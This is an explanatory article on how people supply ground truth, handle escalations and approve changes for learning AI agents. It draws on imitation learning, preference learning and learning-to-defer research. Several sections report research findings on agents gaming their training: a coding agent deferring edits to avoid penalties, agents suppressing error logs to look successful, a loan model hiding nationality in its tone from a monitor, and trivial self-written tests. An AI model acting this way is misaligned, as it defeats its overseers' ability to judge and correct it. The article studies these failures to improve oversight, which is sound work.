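# People in the loop of a learning AI agent: source of ground truth, point of escalation and approver of changes

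## What a learning agent is and the three jobs people do for it

A learning agent is an AI system that acts through tools and changes lastingly as a result of its experience. It might answer an airline's customers or write code. Developers build most such agents around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a system that repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and sees the result until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers once and stops is therefore not an agent. The survey uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that makes this loop possible.

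A learning agent must meet a further condition. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) requires that the agent modify itself, based on its own record or on feedback, to do better later, and that the effect persist. For example, an agent that writes in French for one conversation because the customer asked has not learned anything unless it stores a note such as "this customer prefers French". The survey's definition also requires some self-initiated exploration, but the term "learning agent" is broader and includes systems whose engineers schedule every update.

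These agents depend on people for three jobs. People supply ground truth, the judgement that training and testing treat as correct, even if it is wrong. They handle escalations, making the decisions that the agent hands over instead of acting. They also approve or reject changes to the agent.

### What can change in an agent

Six parts of a learning agent matter here. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training. The system instructions are the text the model reads before every conversation. Memory holds what the agent has saved from earlier work. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent reads when a task calls for it, such as the steps for rebooking a missed connection. Tools are programs the agent can call, such as a booking search or a refund. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and whether it needs someone's consent first. Developers increasingly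 leave the weights unchanged and work on the other parts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift through several years of research.

| Part | How fast it can change | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hours to months | Switch back to a stored copy; without one, train and test again |
| System instructions | As fast as a text edit | Write back the old text |
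| Memory | During or after one conversation | Delete or correct the entry, if it still exists separately |
| Skills | As fast as a text edit | Write back the old procedure |
| Tools | As fast as an edit to a definition; longer for new code | Write back the old definition or code |
| Permissions | As soon as somebody changes a setting | Reset the setting |

Model weights used to change slowly nearly everywhere. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain wrote in September 2025 that the usual interval between model releases in the industry was a few months. The model described in that post, which suggests code edits in the programming tool Cursor, was on a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. By March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, was getting new weights as often as every five hours.

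Whether anyone can undo a change depends mostly on whether somebody kept the old version. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a platform at the company Uniphore that stores old instructions, tool definitions and skills and simply writes them back. For weights it switches to the previous adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of the model. If engineers train a model further and keep no copy, they have to produce the undo as a new change and send it through the same check that has just let the mistake in. (Wang and Qi turn this ease of undoing into a measured quantity, recoverability.)

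Their platform does not cover memory, where mistakes are harder to undo. Gao and colleagues describe systems that add facts after a conversation, merge overlapping ones and delete contradictions. A wrong entry added on Tuesday may be merged into another by Friday, and nobody can then remove it cleanly unless the store keeps earlier versions.

Rollback, which restores a stored earlier version of the agent, also changes only the agent and doesn't undo the effects of its past actions. If an airline agent has been cancelling bookings by mistake, rollback stops the mistakes, but the cancelled bookings stay cancelled until somebody puts the passengers back on their flights.

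### Once round the loop

That airline agent is Wang and Qi's running example, and it is simple enough to follow all the way round.

A customer asks what it would cost to cancel her Friday flight, and the agent cancels it. The platform keeps the trace, a record of every message, tool call and result. An airline employee reads the trace and provides the ground truth by marking the cancellation as wrong, because the customer never agreed to it. A program then searches many marked traces for a common cause and proposes adding a line to the system instructions: "confirm before any cancellation". The platform runs the revised agent on test conversations and compares it with the old one. A person reads the rule and the test results, then approves the rule. Once the rule goes live, the agent should ask each customer before it cancels.

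Escalation happens while the agent is acting on a case. Another customer writes that her father has died and she cannot fly on Friday, and asks the airline to sort it out. She may want a cancellation, a later flight or a refund on compassionate grounds, and a cancelled ticket may be worth nothing. So the agent hands the case to a person, who decides what to do.

In Wang and Qi's own version, a language model acting as judge, rather than a person, approves the new line, and the platform releases it. Machines can take over part of any of the three jobs, and real systems divide the work differently. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for food delivery that learns from its own failed conversations. An outside language model does most of the marking, and cases it cannot confirm may go to people. The agent can pass a conversation to human staff. A new version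 goes live only if it scores at least as well as the old one offline, holds up in an online comparison with the commercial model it is meant to replace, and gets a person's approval. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for supercomputer users in which people do more of the work. Experts supply corrections with written reasons, and human reviewers keep authority over every change that reaches production.

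After an outcome is marked as wrong, deciding what to change requires knowing the cause. Jiang and colleagues sort each confirmed failure by cause: the model, its instructions or skills, a tool or the surrounding software, the judge that flagged the failure, or an infrastructure problem such as a timeout. Only failures caused by the model lead to training. The airline would need to sort its failures the same way. If the instructions never told the agent to ask, adding that line is the right fix. If they did and the agent ignored them, repeating the line may do little, and the weights probably need to change. If the booking tool cancels a ticket whenever the agent requests a price, changing the instructions or the weights won't help.

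### Approving an action and approving a change

A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action, such as cancelling a booking, before the agent takes it. A change gate is the procedure that decides whether a proposed change to the agent goes live. Both may end with someone clicking "approve", but approving a change can affect far more customers. A mistaken approval at the prompt cancels one customer's flight. If an approver lets through the rule "treat any question about cancellation fees as a request to cancel", the agent will apply it to every such question. At 300 questions a day, it will cancel 4,200 bookings if nobody connects the complaints for a fortnight.

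The approver of a change also has less to go on than someone approving a single action, who can read what the customer wrote. The approver of a change has to anticipate customers who have not written yet. Even a rule like "confirm before any cancellation" could do harm in some cases. If a storm cancels a whole flight, the airline may not want its agent to wait for 180 replies before it starts rebooking. Approving actions one at a time can also go wrong, because a busy agent may send so many prompts that people check each one less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. And if a prompt offers "always allow", the person who picks it is approving a change to the agent's permissions, even though they seem to be approving only an action.

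Any such decision can turn out to be a false accept, which lets through something bad, or a false reject, which stops something good. At a change gate, a false reject has lasting effects too. If the approver turns down the confirmation rule, the agent keeps cancelling flights that nobody asked it to cancel.

A verifier, meaning a test, program or model that judges whether a result or a change is good, can make the same two errors. Wang and Qi gave a language-model judge 80 recorded airline conversations, of which a trusted program had failed 42 and passed 38. The judge passed 4 of the 42 bad ones, a false accept rate of 10%, and failed 8 of the 38 good ones, a false reject rate of 21%. Another verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, was about as reliable overall but had more false accepts (21%) and fewer false rejects (12%). On these figures, an airline that mainly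 fears wrongful cancellations should prefer the judge, but the figures are shaky because all four of the judge's false accepts came from a single task that the agent had repeated.

### How the three jobs feed one another

A refused action need not end with the refusal, because a developer can turn it into a training example. Jain gives the plainest version, from the code suggestions in Cursor. The training process awards 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, takes away 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gives 0 when the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

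0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. So the model learns to keep quiet below that point. (Cursor's real formula is more complicated.) The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. An airline could treat refused cancellations in the same way.

Cursor computes its reward directly from what users do. When scoring requires human judgement, people can't mark every case, so developers often train a reward model on a sample of human judgements. The reward model predicts the score a person would give each remaining case, and the agent trains on those predictions. If the staff who marked the sample were lenient about hasty cancellations, the reward model will tend to score them leniently too, across far more conversations than the staff read.

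The way people score actions also changes how often the agent turns to them, so an agent that escalates often may be avoiding penalties rather than being cautious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that it had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. They noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. In an extreme case, a side experiment by Jiang and colleagues trained a version of their agent on a small set of examples to prefer corrected replies over faulty ones, and it ended up handing conversations over immediately. That version passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the training method they kept.

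Bad ground truth also affects which changes are approved. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of agents that handle credit decisions, an automatic gate that relied on outdated labels rejected all 8,490 proposed changes, including the exactly correct change 470 times. A human approver looking at test results computed from those labels would have had little reason to decide differently.

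### Measuring whether raters agree

One way to examine ground truth is to have two people mark the same cases independently. Raw agreement flatters them when most cases are fine, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two members of the airline's staff each mark the same 100 cancellations. They both call the same 85 fine and the same 5 wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each calling five of those fine. They agree on 90 cases. But each of them calls 90 cases fine, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the cases. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A rater who marked every case fine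 would also agree with either colleague 90% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.

Wang and Qi's judge makes a useful contrast. It agreed with the trusted program on 68 of the 80 conversations, which is only 85%, yet their counts give a kappa of about 0.70, because good and bad conversations were nearly balanced and chance agreement was close to a half. (They themselves report a related measure, the Matthews correlation, which also comes to 0.70.)

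Two raters who both learned last year's fare rules will agree on the same errors, so a high kappa does not show that their labels are correct. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and an automated judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Their label stands when they agree, so this step does not catch errors they share.

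### In the loop and on the loop

Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who validates a change. A person in the loop reviews each change. With a person on the loop, an automatic signal drives improvement while people audit outcomes and control what goes live. A closed loop runs without human review. Nearly all the work they survey has people on the loop.

The same terms apply to actions. A person is in the loop if the airline agent waits for their approval before each cancellation, and on the loop if they watch the cancellations go through and can stop the agent. The same agent can need a person's approval for every cancellation but rewrite its memory without review.

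The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are approximate. Jiang and colleagues describe their system as on the loop even though a person approves every release, because each release bundles many repairs and the training runs automatically. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe automatic tests before each release and monitoring of behaviour, but mention no individual sign-off. An agent has to wait for a person in the loop, but it keeps going while a person on the loop catches up. At Composer's fastest pace, if someone takes a day to notice a fault in a version, four newer versions have already come out.

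## Theory: learning from human judgement that can be wrong

The simplest way to use people as ground truth is to record what they do and train the agent to copy it. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. For example, an airline could collect ten thousand conversations handled by its best staff and train the agent to predict their next step. The weakness of behaviour cloning is that good staff rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the agent books the wrong flight, it has to continue a conversation unlike any in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the conversation even further from that data.

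### Copying a teacher and asking one

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the chance that the agent departs from the teacher's choice, measured in situations that the teacher would have reached. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The copying agent's total cost can then exceed the teacher's by as much as

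εT².

The square appears because a slip can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so in the worst case an agent that matches its teacher 99% of the time might get every step wrong. If one slip spoils its own step and every later one, the agent gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The agent acts, and the teacher labels each situation it reached with what they would have done there. Developers add these labels to all the earlier ones, retrain the agent and repeat. The teacher now has to show how to recover from the agent's own mistakes. The excess cost is then at most about

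uεT,

plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations that the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the same ε and the same T, the bound is 1 instead of 100.

That improvement depends on u being small, meaning that a good employee could quickly fix whatever the agent did. If the agent has cancelled a ticket that nobody can reissue, u may be as large as T, and the new bound is then no better than the old one. The proof also assumes that some version of the agent can do well in all these situations, and that the training method will do about as well on average, over many rounds, as the best single version.

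Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a person demonstrated the steering. Extra laps from the person did not help the copying agent, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with about 1,000 labelled images, the agent no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planning program, the copying agent often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one.

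*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the error from copying can also grow in proportion to T if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. The result requires a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, an agent that uses one set of parameters throughout and a model that can represent the teacher exactly. Under those conditions, asking the teacher for labels does not guarantee any improvement. The paper also shows that growth with T² is unavoidable in general when teachers' choices vary, as they often do when two employees handle the same complaint. For robots that choose from a continuous range of movements, errors can compound exponentially whatever the learning procedure, according to a proof cited in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements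 in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

A language-model agent has a further reason to drift, because it reads its own earlier messages, including its mistakes, before each action. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) addresses this by letting the agent start a task and having an expert model take over at a random point. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses a version of DAgger, and its agent with 4 billion parameters scored 27.3% on software-engineering tasks, higher than published agents with 8 billion. In both papers, the teacher is another model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that labelling every situation takes a great deal of expert effort. That effort is the main obstacle to using DAgger with human teachers.

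### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write the ideal one. Developers can fit a reward model to such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each reply a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss.

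Suppose reply A quotes the cancellation fee and asks whether to go ahead, while reply B cancels at once. Out of 100 staff, 80 prefer A. If the model gives both replies the same score, the average loss is 0.693. Scoring A 3 points higher than B reduces the loss only to 0.649, because the model then overestimates the probability that staff prefer A, and the 20 who chose B add a lot to the loss. The loss is lowest, at 0.500, when the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which makes the predicted probability exactly 80%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap between them.

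The fitted scores also give predictions for comparisons that nobody made. If B beats a third reply, C, by 80 to 20 as well, the odds multiply (4 × 4 = 16 to 1) and the model predicts that 94% would prefer A to C. This saves a lot of labelling, but a mistake in judging A against B carries over to the prediction for A against C.

The formula doesn't distinguish between 20 people choosing B for a good reason and 20 people clicking the wrong button. Either way, the model rates the two replies as closer in quality.

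### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Wrong clicks do limited damage. Suppose staff prefer A 90% of the time but click the wrong option 10% of the time. The records will show A chosen in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and the fitted gap will shrink from 2.20 to 1.52. A still comes out ahead, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

Asking several people removes more of this noise. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the chance that a majority is right is

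3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

A majority vote of five such labellers is right 94.2% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that each labeller is right more often than not and that their errors are independent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that without independence, the advantage of a majority can shrink or even become a disadvantage.

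An airline's staff might all misunderstand one fare rule, which applies to 10% of cancellations, and get those cases wrong every time. If each is independently right eight times out of nine on the other 90%, each is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote among three of them is then right only 86.9% of the time, and a vote among a thousand cannot exceed 90%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

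The same work gives a formula for what a correlated group is worth. If γ is the correlation between members' votes, n of them produce a vote share about as steady as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At γ = 0.1 a thousand people count as about ten.

Automated labellers show the same loss. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers, all built on one AI model, that were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 87.7% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is equivalent to two independent votes. It compares the panel with simulated judges that have the same individual error rates but vote independently, and it allows for some items being harder for every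 judge. So an airline that replaces three employees with three copies of one model may not get three independent opinions.

When labellers give scores instead of votes, averaging has a similar limit. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the squared error that remains, however many people take part, as μ² + γV, where μ is their shared bias, V is the variance of a single score and γ is the correlation between scores. If staff overrate replies by half a point on average, with V = 1 and γ = 0.1, a single score has an expected squared error of 1.25. Averaging ten scores reduces it to 0.44, but adding more staff can't reduce it below 0.35. A language model also has biases that repetition won't remove, but its labels are more accurate than an unlimited crowd's whenever its own minimum error is lower.

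Shared bias is particularly harmful in comparisons because it can reverse the order of two replies. Suppose a correct but unwelcome reply deserves a score 0.5 higher than one that simply agrees with the customer. If labellers unconsciously add 1 to any reply that agrees, the fitted gap becomes 0.5 in favour of the wrong reply, which wins about 62% of comparisons. More comparisons only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise. Training then steers the agent towards the replies that score highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an agent against a reward model fitted to people's choices. Collecting questions from both sides of a dispute may not help, because labellers may favour agreement with whoever is asking, and the reward model then learns that agreement itself is good.

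Labelling conditions may also produce shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions change a labeller's state, and with it their preferences. If so, hiring different people to work under the same conditions would not remove the error.

### When people see only part of the work

Even a careful, unbiased person can give misleading feedback if they see only part of what the agent did. Most earlier formal work on RLHF assumed that people see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person sees some observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares two runs by how good they expect each to have been. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to these expectations, but the learning algorithm treats them as judgements of the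 actual runs. With unlimited comparisons, training then favours the agent whose work looks best to the person on average.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. It can let error messages appear in the log or suppress them, in which case a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. Some illustrative numbers show how the incentive arises. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A success leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors. When the log shows no message, a trusting person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so they value the run at −0.6.

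| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and lets errors appear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and suppresses errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this person's choices produces an agent that suppresses errors, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The training rewards suppression unless the person suspects a hidden failure more than 83% of the time when the log is empty.

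Training can also go wrong when the person is too suspicious. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the person tends to take the silence as a sign that the agent skipped the job. Training then favours an agent that prints a long log the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent does something the person dislikes in order to avoid being underrated. They call the suppressed errors deceptive inflation. Assuming that a given run always produces the same observations, they prove that if the best-looking agent is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal agent is not among the best-looking, then the best-looking one must show at least one of these faults. They checked the predictions in small simulations with an artificial evaluator, and they acknowledge that real people do not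 choose as neatly as in the formula.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) express this problem as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse agent can look best only if people overrate it, relative to the better agent, by at least the difference in true value. In the table, people rate honest reporting accurately but overrate suppression by 2.7, well above the true difference of 0.5.

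One possible correction is to model what the person believed when they chose. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in a case where the person could not tell a success with suppressed errors from one without, so no amount of their feedback could reveal how much they would mind the suppression. The method also requires knowing the person's beliefs, although Lang and colleagues show that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values when no such ambiguity remains. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds a simpler precaution for some cases, training the reward model only on what the person saw. A model that also reads hidden parts of the run would attribute the person's choices to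 details they never knew about.

Li and colleagues propose instead adding a monitor that reads the complete run and writes a criticism. A separate verifier checks the criticism against the record, and the agent is penalised if the verifier upholds it. The monitor's reward is c for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly finding none and −c for a wrong report. Even with a fallible verifier, training is guaranteed to end with an honest agent, provided that the verifier's average score is never off by c/2 or more and the penalties outweigh what the agent gains from deception. The accuracy condition is still demanding because it must hold for every possible run and every possible criticism, so a verifier that is accurate on average but has one blind spot does not meet it.

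### Rewarding outcomes or approving steps

An agent trained on outcomes will learn any sequence of actions that ends in a high score, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Alternatively, a person can judge each action by whether it seems a good idea, before its consequences are known. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such "approval-directed agents" in 2014. In a follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction*, the rule is that the agent should choose the action that the human operator would consider best "upon reflection".

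An airline agent with the goal of reducing complaints might make the complaints form hard to find. An approval-directed agent would do so only if it expected the operator to approve. Careless judgement by the operator would probably produce a mediocre agent rather than one that works against them. But the ratings need to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the operator rates the best action 1 and all others 0, and the agent is 90% sure that a customer wants to cancel. It expects a rating of 0.9 for cancelling at once and 0.1 for asking first, so it cancels, even though a wrong cancellation could ruin her trip and a needless question takes only a few seconds.

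Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose each action for the sum of the current and all later rewards:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

MONA trains it to choose the action for the current reward plus an approval score:

r₁ + a₁.

The approval score a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually followed. Any planning ahead that training encourages therefore has to make sense to the overseer. (This approval is a number used in training, not a permission prompt.)

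MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved high score through several actions that work only in combination. In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both score 0.9, while the code might score 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so the agent gets 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones. Under MONA, the agent gets 0.9 for writing either kind of test, so it has no reason to make them easy. In the experiment itself, ordinary training produced simple tests and code that failed on a separate, better set. The MONA agent earned a lower training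 score, but its code did better on that set.

In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with more doubts. The monitor caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality.

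Both methods received the same scores at each step in these experiments, but only MONA ignored later rewards when training an action. So scoring individual steps does not by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. It also does not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds that step scores have no inherent statistical advantage over a single score for the whole task if the training data covers enough of the possible situations. The case for MONA is therefore about the agent's incentives. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it can still gain by influencing its current approval score, for instance by making a bad action sound sensible.

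The protection also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the decision-making model finished the task, and how well it did determined the approval score. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues the task, without watching it continue. Models and programs supplied the approval scores in their experiments, so the results don't show how well people would score actions.

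MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. An agent can still flatter a customer in one reply, or write code that just contains the expected test answers. Developers have to choose steps small enough for a person to judge, and a very capable agent might do serious harm within one such step. They also give up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that baffled top players at first but later proved brilliant. Training can also look a limited number of steps ahead, which improved performance in a small simulated world but made cheating more likely. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

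*RLHS* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It shows people the simulated consequences of an action before they rate it, because people often predict consequences badly. Farquhar and colleagues object that this brings outcomes back into the reward, along with the incentive to manipulate them. Which approach is better depends on whether people's predictions or the observed outcomes are easier to get wrong. Under MONA, staff who wrongly believe passengers like automatic rebooking would keep approving it until somebody read the complaints and changed the scores.

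## Theory: when an agent should hand a decision to a person

Escalating a decision takes a person's time, and that person may also decide wrongly, so an agent that escalates every decision is not necessarily safer than one that escalates only some.

### What a question has to be worth

The oldest rule for this choice comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and gave weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to read a character. He published the general trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. The rule, now called Chow's rule, is that a machine should reject a case when its expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule in this form for any measure of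 loss.

Let p be the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, and let w_e, w_c and w_r be the costs of an error, a correct answer and a rejection. Answering costs p·w_e + (1 − p)·w_c on average, so rejecting is cheaper when

p > (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

If the penalty is 500 for an error, 3 for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, the threshold is a 0.6% chance of error. The machine should answer only when its answer is at least 99.4% likely to be correct.

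Chow's rule charges a fixed price for a rejection, whatever happens next. An airline needs to allow for mistakes by the employee who takes over. Let H be the harm from a wrong action, c the cost of a review and m the share of wrong actions that the reviewer misses. The agent should escalate when

pH > c + m·pH.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong action does harm of 500, and a review costs 3.

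| Who decides | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 0.02 × 500 | 10 |
| A reviewer who misses 10% of errors | 3 + 0.10 × 10 | 4 |
| A reviewer who misses 86% of errors | 3 + 0.86 × 10 | 11.6 |

Researchers have measured a miss rate as high as the one in the third row among people approving agents' actions. With such a reviewer, the airline ends up worse off than if it had let the agent act without review. The review breaks even at a miss rate of 1 − c/(pH), which is 70% here.

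The same inequality gives the error chance above which asking is worthwhile:

p > c / ((1 − m)H).

How often the agent should escalate depends on the reviewer as well as on the agent. It should ask the careful reviewer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.67%, but the careless one only when that chance is above 4.3%.

The calculation leaves out false rejects. If the careful reviewer also stops 5% of good actions, and each of those costs the airline 20, the expected loss rises by 0.98 × 0.05 × 20, or about 1, to roughly 5. Review is still worthwhile, but a reviewer who stopped 40% of good actions would add almost 8 to the loss and cancel the benefit.

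A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to know p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If the agent estimates its chance of error at 0.5% when it is really 2%, it will act alone and lose 10 on average instead of 4. Developers can also use cruder triggers that need no probability. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turns to the user after a safety check has repeatedly blocked it.

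### Asking where the person is better

Designing an agent to escalate whenever it is unsure assumes that the person will do better on those cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel question this in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) with the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But the doctor may be even worse at spotting them, in which case the model should give its own answer despite its low confidence. The doctor may also be so good at diagnosing some other illnesses that the model should pass them on even when it is fairly confident.

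Madras and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system learns to predict whether the model or the person will do better on each case. They prove that this reduces to ordinary rejection if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Chow's fixed penalty for rejecting a case is therefore a reasonable simplification when the person is equally reliable on all cases.

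Suppose an airline receives 100 requests of each of these kinds.

| Kind of request | Agent is right | Staff are right |
|---|---|---|
| Refund after a death in the family | 70% | 90% |
| Ticket with an obscure fare rule | 60% | 50% |
| Passenger with a medical condition | 90% | 98% |

If the agent escalates requests it is less than 80% sure about, staff get the bereavement refunds and the fare rules. The airline then handles 90 + 50 + 90 = 230 of the 300 requests correctly. If the agent instead escalates the requests that staff handle better than it does, staff get the bereavement refunds and the medical cases, and the total is 90 + 60 + 98 = 248. Staff answer 200 requests in both cases.

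*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the most accurate system defers to a person exactly when, given what the model can see, the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The person may also have information that the model lacks. For example, an employee on the telephone can hear that a customer is distressed. The system has to learn from past cases when such information tends to help.

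That version of the rule counts only errors and leaves out the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as α times the person's error, plus a fixed β for asking. The calculation with the careful reviewer has the same form, with α = 500 and β = 3. The reviewer leaves a 0.2% chance of a wrong outcome, which adds 1 on average, and the review adds 3, for a total of 4.

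To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the model alongside its outputs for the possible answers. Training raises the output for the correct answer on every example, and also raises the defer output on examples where the person was right. If the person is right with probability q, ideal training gives "defer" a share of q/(1 + q) and gives each answer a share equal to its probability of being correct divided by (1 + q). Suppose the correct response to a request is a refund with probability 50%, a later flight with 30% and a cancellation with 20%. If staff are right 60% of the time, "defer" gets 0.375 and "refund" gets 0.313, so the system defers. If staff are right 40% of the time, "defer" drops to 0.286 and "refund" rises to 0.357, so the system offers the refund.

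Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together, because a small model can't be good at everything and should concentrate on cases where the person is weak. Their example has two groups of cases and a model that can only separate the answers with a straight line. The model handles neither group well when trained on both, but it can fit one if the person takes the other.

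Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that joint training makes a system depend on people being available, because the model is worst at the cases it is trained to hand over. If the airline's bereavement desk closes at night, a jointly trained agent would have to handle requests it had barely learned to handle. They prefer to train the model on all cases and estimate people's accuracy separately. This seems safer for a learning agent, though it may waste some of a small model's capacity. Either way, the airline has to keep comparing the agent's accuracy with people's, because the agent may no longer need help with obscure fare rules once it has learned them, and may need more help if it has forgotten something.

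### A guarantee about when to ask

Learning to defer needs a record of what people decided in similar cases. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen may have no such record, only a language model's list of possible next steps and a probability for each. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called KnowNo for deciding whether such a robot should act or ask. In one example, somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

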